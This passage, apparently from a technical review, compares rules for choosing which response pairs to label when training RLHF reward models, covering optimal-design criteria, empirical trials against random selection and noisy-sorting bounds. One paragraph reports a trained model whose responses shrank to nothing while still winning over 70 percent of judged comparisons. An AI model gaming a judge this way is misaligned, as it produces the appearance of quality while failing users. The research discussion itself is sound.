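| Labels on the trade-off pair | Labels on the second pair | Standard error of the first gap | Standard error of the second gap | Determinant |
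|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.20 | unlimited | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1,050 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 882 |

The even division is D-optimal. The G-optimal design gives about 70 labels to the second pair, because each label on that pair is less informative. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria lead to the same design when all labels are equally noisy, but under Bradley–Terry the noise depends on the gap in reward between the two responses.

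The calculation is also circular, because the best pairs depend on $p$, which depends on the weights the developer is trying to estimate. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains. The developer can use the current estimate of the weights and update it after each batch. Alternatively, the developer can leave out $p(1-p)$ and spread the pairs over the features alone, and so fix the whole design before any labels arrive.

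### Moderate gaps and broad coverage

Shen and colleagues use a reward model's last-layer features to calculate the Fisher information of a batch of comparisons, and choose each batch to maximise the determinant of that matrix. A second version adds the information from earlier labels, so that a new batch doesn't measure the same directions again. They prefer this criterion, known as D-optimality, because it doesn't require inverting the matrix and the developer doesn't have to specify which predictions matter.

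They conclude that a good dataset covers the feature space widely and compares responses with moderate reward differences. They liken a comparison with a large reward difference to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either player's ability.

To test this, the researchers compared eight selection rules on two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model labelled the pairs instead of people. In each round, they used each rule to choose 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs from a fresh pool drawn from 500 prompts, and retrained the reward model. They measured how well it ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

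The two D-optimal rules did best and varied least between runs. They outperformed, among others, the near-tie rule, which chose the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 50 percent, and a rule that chose the pairs with the largest predicted reward differences. D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches. Since retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, Shen and colleagues recommend frequent updates. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made most rules more efficient, especially the near-tie rule.

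This result is consistent with the high weight that Fisher information gives to ties, because a tie is better only when the feature difference is held fixed. In practice, responses with very different features usually differ in reward as well, so choosing only the closest ties tends to select similar responses. Ties alone also can't determine the overall size of the reward model's weights. A D-optimal rule chooses a near-tie when the responses' features differ enough, and otherwise chooses a pair with a moderate reward gap and a larger feature difference.

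### Labels for pairs whose winner is unknown

Zhao and Jun want the reward model to predict the right winner for every pair in a pool. They object to D- and G-optimal designs because a wide confidence interval does no harm if it excludes zero, and this objection leads to a different criterion. After enough labels, the error in a predicted gap is very probably smaller than a multiple of its standard error, $\sqrt{z^\top I^{-1}z}$. The predicted winner is correct if this error is smaller than the gap. The standard error can therefore be ten times larger for a gap of 2 than for a gap of 0.2.

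Let $\lambda_z$ be the share of labels that goes to pair $z$. Zhao and Jun choose the shares that minimise

$$\max_z \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}}{|z^\top\theta^*|}, \qquad H(\lambda)=\sum_z \lambda_z\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top .$$

The numerator is the G-optimal criterion, and the denominator is the margin, the size of the true reward gap. The margins are unknown at the start, so the method works in rounds. It begins with a G-optimal batch to get a rough estimate. Each later round designs a batch for the undecided pairs, halves the target margin, and drops every pair whose estimated gap is clearly larger than that margin.

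The final model identifies every winner correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the developer chooses $\delta$. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of labels is $\rho^*$, the square of the minimum above, plus terms that don't depend on how nearly tied the responses are. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that achieves the same reliability on every problem. The $\rho^*$ term is at most 1.2 times the lower bound's measure of difficulty if no reward gap is larger than 2, at most 7 times if none is larger than 4, and at most 51 times if none is larger than 6.

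The remaining terms are very large. For 1,000 pairs with ten features, a largest gap of 2 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula for the first batch gives more than seven million labels, or over 7,000 per pair. The proof also requires the developer to label the whole list of chosen pairs again at the end, because its confidence bound is valid only if earlier answers don't influence which pairs appear in the data. The theorem is a reason to take the criterion seriously, but its formula requires too many labels to be practical.

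It also assumes that the smallest margin in the pool is greater than zero. An exact tie has no winner, and the number of labels needed to settle a near-tie grows with the inverse square of its margin (the section on noisy labels gives figures). A pool of 280,000 pairs will almost certainly contain margins too small for any realistic labelling budget to settle. A developer could avoid this by stopping the rounds at a chosen margin, such as 0.2, and accepting either answer for pairs with smaller margins.

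Zhao and Jun's greedy version is more practical. For each pair, it subtracts the absolute value of the estimated gap from the half-width of that gap's confidence interval, then shows the labeller the pair with the largest result. A pair with an estimated gap of 2, give or take 1.5, scores −0.5, which is negative because the interval excludes zero. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.1, give or take 0.6, scores 0.5, so the rule chooses the second pair even though its interval is narrower.

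The greedy rule provably needs fewer labels than a rule that looks only at width in a simple case where $d$ pairs share no features, all but one have a gap of 1, and the last has a small gap $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width-only rule needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels and the greedy rule needs $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a last gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. The whole reduction comes from no longer labelling pairs whose winner is clear, which a developer could also do with the width-only rule.

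In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on features from a 2-billion-parameter language model, using Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used batches of 50 labels and averaged results over 50 runs. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule.

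They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. On average, the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at three labelling budgets. Its advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In a synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features, the full method separated more of the estimated gaps from zero than any alternative, at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Sixty pairs had margins between 0.61 and 1.00, and forty had margins below 0.1. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps did much worse than every other method. The forty hard pairs were so similar to one another that labelling them gave little information about the other features, which left many of the easy pairs uncertain. This supports Shen and colleagues' view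 that near-ties alone make a poor dataset. The two groups still disagree about pairs with an obvious winner but a very uncertain gap, which a D-optimal rule may choose and Zhao and Jun's rule will not.

### Full ranking, best response or trained policy

That disagreement comes from different aims. Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of 2, 1.8, 0 and −0.2 and share no features. Labellers may compare only neighbours in this order. The table shows how someone who already knew the rewards would divide the labels among the three pairs for each of four aims.

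| What the labels should determine | A and B (gap 0.2) | B and C (gap 1.8) | C and D (gap 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of every gap (D-optimal) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The winner of every pair | 49% | 1% | 49% |
| Which response is best | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| The best trained policy | 42% | 39% | 19% |

The second row follows Zhao and Jun's criterion, and the third applies the same ratio only to pairs that include A. If only the best response matters, the order of C and D is irrelevant, and nearly all the labels go to the pair A and B.

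The last row assumes that the starting model produces all four responses equally often and that the penalty for drifting from it has a strength of 1. The ideal RLHF-trained model would then produce A 48 percent of the time, B 40 percent, C 7 percent and D 5 percent. Small errors in the reward estimates cause a loss of about half the variance of those errors, with each response weighted by these probabilities. The comparison of B with C gets 39 percent of the labels even though its winner is obvious, because the size of the reward gap between them determines how much probability should move from C and D to A and B.

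#### When only the best response matters

In the third row, 95 percent of the budget goes to avoiding a mistake that would lose 0.2 points of reward. Gaps between responses can be arbitrarily small, so Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do not try to identify the best response. They instead minimise simple regret, the reward lost by using the response that the model scores highest. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses then adds almost no regret. They also point out that comparing two good responses with similar features gives little information, and that comparing one of them with a worse but different response can be more useful.

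Their method chooses all the pairs before labelling begins, using a G-optimal design that ignores the noise weight. With $d$ features and $T$ labels, they prove that the regret on the worst prompt is at most about $d/\sqrt T$, and that no method can in general improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 18,000. With ten features, the upper bound on average regret stays above 2, the largest loss possible in their setting, until the developer has bought more than 400,000 labels, so it is of very little use for a budget of a few thousand.

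Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, also measure the loss on the worst prompt. Their rule shows the pair with the widest confidence interval. The theoretical version updates after each label, and the practical version updates after each batch. To show how random sampling can fail, they construct a pool in which all the prompts but one have the same feature difference. A random sample will probably miss the exception, and the fitted model then prefers the wrong response to that prompt. With 1,001 prompts, this error lowers the reward by 6.9 points on that prompt but by only 0.007 on average over the pool. The example matters most to a developer who can't tolerate a rare bad answer.

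In Das and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, a reward model trained on labels for 250 selected pairs was more accurate than one trained on labels for 2,000 random pairs. On the Anthropic preference data, a language model trained with their selection rule beat one trained with random selection in about 60 percent of comparisons, as judged by a reward model. They had filled more than half of that training pool with pairs close in reward so that careful selection would matter. Zhao and Jun object to the measure itself, because a model can pick the best response every time and still misorder the second and third.

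#### When the trained policy matters

RLHF doesn't need every reward to be equally accurate, since errors matter most on responses that the trained model is likely to produce. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, turn this into a design criterion for direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the language model itself supplies the reward scores. They minimise

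$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I_\pi(\theta^*)\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the chosen pairs, where $z$ measures how the reward gap responds to each parameter, and $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its inverse in the directions that comparisons can measure. The matrix $I_\pi$ measures how sensitive the ideal policy is to each direction, and the trace sums the estimation errors with those weights. With enough labels, the trace divided by the number of labels is, up to constants, both an upper bound on the policy's loss and a lower bound on the loss of any method. The constants absorb the factor $p(1-p)$, so the criterion does not favour near-ties.

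The ideal policy is unknown before labelling, so Han and colleagues substitute the starting model. The penalty for drift keeps the two fairly close. In simulations, this substitute did almost as well as a design based on the true parameters, and both beat uniform sampling. Developers who label whatever pairs the model generates are in effect sampling pairs according to how often the starting model would write the responses. This method did badly in the simulations and, in the simplest one, barely improved with more labels.

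They then trained real language models. With 175 labels on film-review prompts, the chosen pairs gave a better balance of reward and drift than arbitrary pairs did. On the Anthropic data, where GPT-4.1 judged the responses, the chosen pairs also led to a higher win rate. The reported budgets were 80,400 and 96,480 labels out of 160,800, so this experiment shows little about small budgets.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the language model generates the pairs. Half the time, the current model writes both responses. Otherwise, one comes from a version that exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a version that partly reverses it. In the exact form of the method, the chance of showing a pair is its chance under ordinary sampling multiplied by a factor proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the current model's predicted probability that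 the labeller prefers the first response. This factor is 2.4 times as large for a pair with a predicted reward gap of 2 as for a predicted tie. It cancels the noise weight in the Fisher information, so the labels measure each parameter direction about as precisely as the policy requires.

Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on an 8-billion-parameter model, using a reward model to provide the labels. In a second round of training, it reached the other methods' final reward with about 40 percent less training, and therefore fewer labels. The resulting model had a final reward of −9.80, against −10.16 for ordinary sampling, and had drifted less from the starting model. Generating each pair took about one and a half times as much computation, which is a small added expense when people provide the labels.

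Feng and colleagues also write that labellers' answers are most informative when two responses are similar in quality, which is correct for a single label if the feature difference is fixed. But their sampling method shows more pairs with clear predicted winners than ordinary sampling does, because the policy depends on the size of the gap in quality between responses. A developer training a policy therefore has a reason to buy some labels that would be unnecessary under Zhao and Jun's criterion.

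## The case for choosing at random, and the trials that test it

All the selection rules described so far need a calculation before anyone labels a pair, and most need a new one after every batch. A developer who draws pairs at random skips this work. Labellers can also start on the whole dataset at once, because the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier labels.

Random pairs also include some that a mistaken reward model would never select, and together they represent the pool they came from. If a developer keeps 500 random pairs out of training, a reward model's accuracy on them will usually be within four percentage points of its accuracy on the whole pool. Pairs that a rule picked for being informative don't give such an estimate unless they are weighted to correct for the selection. That weighting works only if every pair had a known chance of selection above zero, and a rule that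 always takes the highest-scoring pair gives most pairs no chance.

A developer also has to commit to a selection rule before knowing whether it works. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, studied the general practice of letting a model choose its own training examples. On a given dataset some rule usually beat random choice, but the winning rule varied from one dataset to the next. A developer can't try every rule, because each one selects different examples and needs its own labels. Checking a rule against random choice also requires labelling randomly chosen examples, which is the expense the rule was meant to avoid.

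### Reusing the labels for a later model

Labels usually stay in use longer than the model that helped to select them. Lowell and colleagues therefore tested what happens when one model chooses the examples and another learns from them. They used three kinds of text classifier on four datasets, and selected the examples whose predictions were most uncertain. Once a fifth of the pool had labels, the selected examples gave higher accuracy than random ones in 10 of 12 cases when the two models were of the same kind, but in only 10 of 24 when they were of different kinds. Many of the differences were under one percentage point, but selection gave no reliable benefit to a different kind of model.

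Selected data transfers more easily between language models with similar pretraining. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with three such models in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*. Across 72 combinations of dataset, selection rule and pair of models, the selected data beat random data 40 times, made no significant difference 15 times and did worse 17 times. Leaving out the results from the first 500 of 1,500 labels changed these counts to 56, 11 and 5. A rule that considered only uncertainty accounted for 11 of the 17 failures, and a rule that also spread its choices over different kinds of example accounted for 2. The argument for choosing at random so that data can be reused with another model is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, and is strongest for small datasets. Both studies used classification labels, so they are only indirect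 evidence about preferences.

### A trial with similar responses

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Giyeong Oh and colleagues compared random choice with an active rule on four language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used online DPO, in which the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels some of the pairs, and the model is trained on those labels before it writes more. The three tasks were avoiding harmful answers, being helpful and following general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each.

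The active rule first keeps the prompts where the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning the model could plausibly have written many different things. From those prompts, it then takes the pairs with the widest gap in the language model's own reward scores. It therefore favours pairs with a clear predicted winner, which is nearly the opposite of favouring pairs where the prediction is evenly split.

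The judges were also models. Three were reward models, and the other three were different sizes of GPT-5. Of the reward models, DeBERTa is weak, Skywork is strong, and Beaver specialises in safety. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. The table averages the win rates that Oh and colleagues report for each judge, and nearly every figure is based on three training runs.

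| Judge | Combinations of task and model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, active rule | Combinations where random did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 3 | 67% | 75% | 0 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 85% | 80% | 7 |
| Skywork | 9 | 64% | 65% | 4 |
| GPT-5 (three sizes) | 6 | 68% | 60% | 6 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the active rule brings a negligible improvement. But with the GPT-5 judges, random choice did better in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. In two of them, the model trained on actively chosen pairs lost slightly more often than it won against the model it started from.

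A model could have a high win rate and still lose general abilities, which Oh and colleagues measured as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In one run of Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet their win rate was still above 70 percent.

Average accuracy fell by more than five points in seven of the 27 combinations under random choice and in three under the active rule. These averages probably reflect a few very bad runs. Gemma-2B with Beaver lost 9.55 points on average under random choice, with a standard deviation of 15.90, which is roughly what would result if one of the three runs lost 28 points and the other two hardly changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that the active rule may steady training in fragile cases, but three runs per combination are too few to tell.

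The active rule was also slow. One cycle of writing responses, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, against 9 seconds with random choice. The extra time is a serious objection only if a language model does the labelling. At the $1.75 an hour quoted earlier for renting a processor, the extra 172 seconds cost about 8 cents, and perhaps twice that on the faster processor used here. If a cycle covers 64 pairs, labels for it would cost $32 to $64 from humans and 6 to 64 cents from a language model.

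Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of modern pretraining. They argue that a pretrained model needs little steering, so almost any pair of its own responses is good enough to learn from. They tested only one active selection rule, and they leave open whether the result would hold for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

### A trial with very different responses

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that selection rules can have a large advantage over random choice, and their best rules also favour pairs with wide gaps. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they collected one response from each of 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. The selection rule then chose one of the 435 possible pairs.

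A language model, Qwen3-235B, scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. An ensemble of 20 small networks, built on an existing reward model, guided the active rules by predicting each response's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction.

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules. For each rule, they trained a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the improvement over that starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model's score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's score comes from RewardBench 2, a standard test.

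| Pair shown for each prompt | Responses the annotator must score | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four random responses, and another of the four | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large Qwen model's response and a small one's | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
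| Two responses that may each be the best | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Probable best response and its strongest rival | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Probable best and probable worst (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB are new rules for choosing which pairs to label. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule than with 60,000 random pairs, so it needed at least five-sixths fewer labels. Reward models needed 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, which is about a third fewer labels.

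The rule in the fourth row needs no labels, because it always pairs the same two Qwen models and assumes that the large one wins, yet it produced the best language model. For DPO, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing which responses to train on, and little from the annotator's labels. Good responses alone are not enough. The rule that pairs two possible winners gained almost nothing, although its preferred responses scored 4.86 on average and the others 4.58. DRTS paired responses that averaged 4.75 and 1.97.

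The advantage for reward models is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection five times, DRTS gained 0.277 on average and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as the single random run in the table. They had also picked each active rule's settings from 12 combinations by scoring them on the same benchmark, which may account for some of the difference, since random choice has no such settings to tune. The language model's gain held up better in the repeats, at 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB.

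Even that gain depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gained 0.166, DRTS 0.181 and DeltaUCB 0.175, and scores typically varied by about 0.015 between runs. The fixed pairing of two Qwen models gained 0.145, less than random choice. Random choice needed a large dataset to reach its score, so DRTS and DeltaUCB still had the advantage of needing fewer labels.

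DRTS and DeltaUCB selected pairs using a Qwen-based reward model, and those pairs helped a model from the Llama family, so data selected with one model can be reused to train another. But the Qwen pairing shows that reuse has a risk, because pairs that work very well for DPO can make a poor reward model.

### Ensembles before and since

In an earlier trial, reported in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested three rules for choosing comparisons and found that none did significantly better than random choice. They trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The first rule chose the comparison whose prediction was closest to 50 percent, the second chose the one on which the members of an ensemble disagreed most,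 and the third followed the scores of a randomly chosen member of the ensemble.

Gleave and Irving traced the failure to the ensemble. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether ensembles disagreed most where their errors were largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, even with 42 members. They suspected that the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model.

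Later work has had more success with the same idea. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google DeepMind in which a 9-billion-parameter language model writes 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the label for every pair, and the system requests a label for the pair where the predictions vary most. Each network includes a fixed random component, which helps keep the networks different. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched a conventional method that used 200,000.

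This tenfold saving is relative to the conventional method, not to choosing pairs at random. The conventional method collected all its labels on responses from the starting model, while the new system updated both its models after every 64 labels. A version with the same frequent updates but random pairs also beat the conventional method. Choosing pairs by ensemble variance improved on that version, but Asghari and colleagues show the difference only as curves on a graph. A reward model simulated all the labels.

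Other tests of active selection have had mixed results. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule and Shen and colleagues' D-optimal rules beat random choice. Active selection improved Zhou and Biyik's ensemble when the labels were simulated, but not when they came from humans.

Active selection has also worked for process reward models, which judge each step of a worked solution instead of comparing whole responses. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 solutions to maths problems. A language model supplied the labels, which are not preferences but mark each step as right or wrong up to the first mistake. The researchers requested labels for a solution if, for any step up to the first apparent mistake, the prediction's confidence was below 95 percent or the predictions of an ensemble differed by more than a small amount.

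With half the labels, the selected data matched the score from the full dataset and beat random choice by 3.3 percent. Leaving out either part of the rule made the results worse. Active selection probably suits this task better than it suits preference labelling. A step in a proof is usually right or wrong, so an uncertain prediction mostly means the model needs more training. An uncertain prediction about two summaries may only mean that people have no strong preference between them.

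### Why the trials disagree

The two main trials used similar rules on very different pools of responses. Oh and colleagues took all the responses to a prompt from one model, so even the widest predicted gap may have been small. Melikidze and colleagues had responses from 30 models and tested the effect of the pool by also running DRTS on smaller ones. The language model gained 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and only 0.017 with the 15 largest, whose responses were uniformly strong.

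The trials also measured different things. In the table of nine rules, InfoMax gave a slightly better reward model than random choice but a much worse language model. Oh and colleagues measured only the trained language model, so active selection might still have improved a separate reward model.

Labels from a model are easier to learn from than labels from people. Qwen3-235B scored responses with its sampling randomness switched off, so it should give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same question. Asghari and colleagues' simulated labels were noisy, but the noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula that their reward model assumes. Human labels have neither advantage. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from selecting comparisons when they used human labels, and neither did Zhou and Biyik. Selection can still help with human labels, since Zhao and Jun found gains on human preference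 data.

Selection rules based on uncertainty also need uncertainty estimates that track the model's errors, and calibrated predictions do not guarantee this. Gleave and Irving's reward models were well calibrated, so predictions made with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time, but disagreement within the ensemble was still a poor guide to where the errors were. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out a framework for testing reward models' confidence bounds as well as their predictions. A developer could run such a test on labels for randomly chosen comparisons before adopting active selection.

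The size of the budget matters most when the pool is fixed. A developer who can afford to label every pair ends up with the same dataset under any rule, so the advantage of selection must shrink as the budget approaches the size of the pool. A system that keeps generating new responses never exhausts its pool. Asghari and colleagues expect their method's advantage to grow to a thousandfold at a million labels, but they extrapolated this from a fitted curve, and the comparison is again with the conventional method. With very few labels, the model may be too inaccurate to choose well, which would fit the early failures that Jelenić and colleagues saw.

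### Tests of the order-theoretic rule

None of these trials chose pairs by counting linear extensions, and apparently no published trial has trained a language reward model this way. The closest method is Gleave and Irving's rule, which picks the pair whose predicted preference is nearest 50 percent. If labels had no noise, this rule would choose the pair that splits the probability most evenly. With human labels, it also picks near-ties, which Gleave and Irving think is why it failed.

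In two of the trials, the order-theoretic rule would not have favoured any pair over a random one. Melikidze and colleagues used one label per prompt, and before that label is collected, each of the 435 pairs splits the possible rankings exactly in half, so every pair satisfies the rule. The same is true of Asghari and colleagues' 120 pairs per prompt. Where active selection did better than random choice in these trials, it did so by predicting the quality of the responses. The rule doesn't use such predictions, because it only counts rankings.

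Sorting algorithms are closely related to the rule and have produced good rankings. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It!*, repeatedly sorted the same items with Quicksort, a standard algorithm, under Bradley–Terry noise. This worked much better than comparing random pairs and matched the leading active methods with far less computation. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024), which used a language model to compare texts, reports that a sorting method typically needed about 30 percent as many comparisons as random pairs scored with Elo, the chess rating system. Neither study trained a reward model.

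A direct test would need several labels per prompt, so a fixed number of labels would cover fewer prompts. With 10,000 labels, a developer could sort eight responses to each of about 600 prompts, or compare one random pair for each of 10,000 prompts. Sorting avoids redundant labels within a prompt, but the random pairs cover about 16 times as many prompts, which may help because a reward model has to score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled.

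## Do the guarantees survive noisy labels?

Plain halving, which deletes every ranking that a label contradicts, has no protection against mistakes. Suppose the true ranking of the four responses is ABCD. The labeller correctly puts A above B and C above D, but then wrongly puts C above A. The program deletes ABCD, and no later answer can bring it back. If the labeller next correctly puts B above D, only CABD remains. Because this ranking has C above A and A above B, it also has C above B, which is wrong even though nobody compared that pair.

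An efficient sorting method can't detect a wrong label from the labels it collects. It uses only comparisons that earlier labels leave undecided, so either answer is consistent with some remaining ranking, and it skips as redundant the comparisons that could have exposed the error. If a prompt with eight responses takes 16 labels, the chance that all of them are correct is 44 percent when labellers err 5 percent of the time, and 1 percent when they err 25 percent of the time. The bounds on the number of comparisons still hold after a mistake, but the resulting ranking is wrong.

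### Asking the same question again

The simplest way to reduce label noise is to collect several votes on each pair and follow the majority. Let $\tfrac12+\gamma$ be the chance that one vote is right. If the votes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that the chance that a majority of $m$ votes is wrong is at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. Getting this bound below 5 percent takes 24 votes when labellers are right 75 percent of the time, and about 600 when they are right 55 percent of the time.

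Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and fixing the number of votes in advance wastes some of them. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a rule that updates the probability of each answer after every vote and stops once one answer is sufficiently certain. The rule stops when one response leads by three votes if labellers are right 75 percent of the time, or by 15 votes if they are right 55 percent of the time.

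| Chance that one vote is right | Votes by Hoeffding's bound | Votes by exact calculation | Average votes with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 | 9 | at most 6 |
| 55% | 600 | about 270 | at most 150 |

A 5 percent error rate on each pair is still too high for a complete ranking. Sorting eight responses by insertion can take 17 comparisons, and the chance of getting them all right is only 42 percent. If labellers are right 75 percent of the time, raising that chance to 95 percent requires them to vote on each pair compared until one response leads by six votes. That takes about 12 votes per comparison, or about 200 labels for a prompt with only 28 pairs.

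Few developers would want to buy so many labels for one prompt. A reward model already averages out some noise across pairs, because it gives similar scores to responses with similar features. Labelling an old pair again is therefore worthwhile only if it helps more than labelling a new pair.

Repeated votes can also be hard to get from the same person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average. Votes from different people count as repetitions only if those people have the same preference.

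### What a noisy label is worth

Soft updating, the Bayesian alternative, reweights rankings instead of deleting them. With an error rate of 25 percent, each label multiplies the weight of the rankings it contradicts by 1/3, relative to the others. In the example, after the mistaken label on A and C, the three rankings with A above C, out of six, together keep a quarter of the probability instead of none. One correct label on the same pair brings them back to half.

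The information gain formula gives the average value of such a label, which is $I(\varepsilon)=1-h(\varepsilon)$ bits for an even split when every label has the same error rate $\varepsilon$. The last column below shows the 15.3 bits in a ranking of eight responses divided by this amount.

| Error rate | Even split | Split of 1/3 | Labels to rank eight responses, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 bits | 0.918 bits | 16 |
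| 5% | 0.714 bits | 0.648 bits | 22 |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.479 bits | 29 |
| 25% | 0.189 bits | 0.169 bits | 82 |
| 45% | 0.0072 bits | 0.0064 bits | about 2,100 |

Noise removes far more information from labels than uneven splits do. An error rate of 25 percent removes 81 percent of the information in an evenly split label, while a split of 1/3 removes only 11 percent of what is left. Raising the guaranteed split from 0.2764 to 1/3, the aim of decades of work on the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, would increase the information per label from 0.152 to 0.169 bits at this error rate. A developer could get the same proportional improvement by reducing the labellers' error rate from 25 to a little under 24 percent, which clearer instructions may well achieve.

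The last column also shows that, with an error rate of 10 percent, reliably ranking eight responses already takes more labels than there are pairs. Careful selection can still reduce the number of repetitions, but a developer can no longer expect to learn the exact ranking while leaving many pairs unlabelled.

These figures are minimums, and showing that a method comes close to them takes more than dividing the total information needed by the expected information per question. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found two flaws in an influential 2008 proof about binary search with errors. The proof relied on this division, which is not automatically valid for expected values. It also treated the answers to questions in one part of the list as independent trials, although earlier answers had determined which questions fell there.

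### Searching a ranked list with noisy labels

Binary insertion places a new response by searching a ranked list, and this search still works well when labels are noisy. In 1974, Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov analysed a method that uses soft updating to find the right one of $n$ places. As Gu and Xu state the result, the method has a chance of error of at most $\delta$ and needs on average at most

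$$\frac{\log_2 n+\log_2(1/\delta)+\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

labels. It assumes that the errors are independent, that asking again gives a fresh answer, and that every comparison has the same known error rate.

For long lists, this is close to the minimum. With a million places, an error rate of 25 percent and a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound is 137 labels, while ordinary binary search with early-stopping votes would take up to 240 on average. But with 16 places, the bound is 52 labels and the voting method needs at most 32, so a developer with a few responses per prompt can use the simpler method.

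Dereniowski and colleagues prove a similar bound for the worst case. A question that splits the probability exactly in half may not exist, because a single place can hold much of it. Their method handles this by repeating one question for a while and then setting aside the place that prevented an even split. The total number of questions stays at $\log_2 n/I(\varepsilon)$ plus smaller terms, so the uneven splits don't increase the leading term.

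A constant error rate is unrealistic for responses, since comparisons get harder as the new response approaches its proper place. In 2007, Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg proposed a model in which the chance that the new response wins can take any value, as long as it never falls as the search moves down the list. Bradley–Terry labels satisfy this condition. The method only has to find a place where the chance of winning is close enough to 50 percent, rather than the exact place. If "close enough" means within 10 percentage points, the method can ignore reward gaps smaller than about 0.4 under Bradley–Terry.

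Karp and Kleinberg proved that the number of labels grows as $\log n$ divided by the square of this tolerance, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But the constant is very large. Gretta and Price (2023) estimate in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms would beat plain repetition only on lists of more than $10^{10^{11}}$ items.

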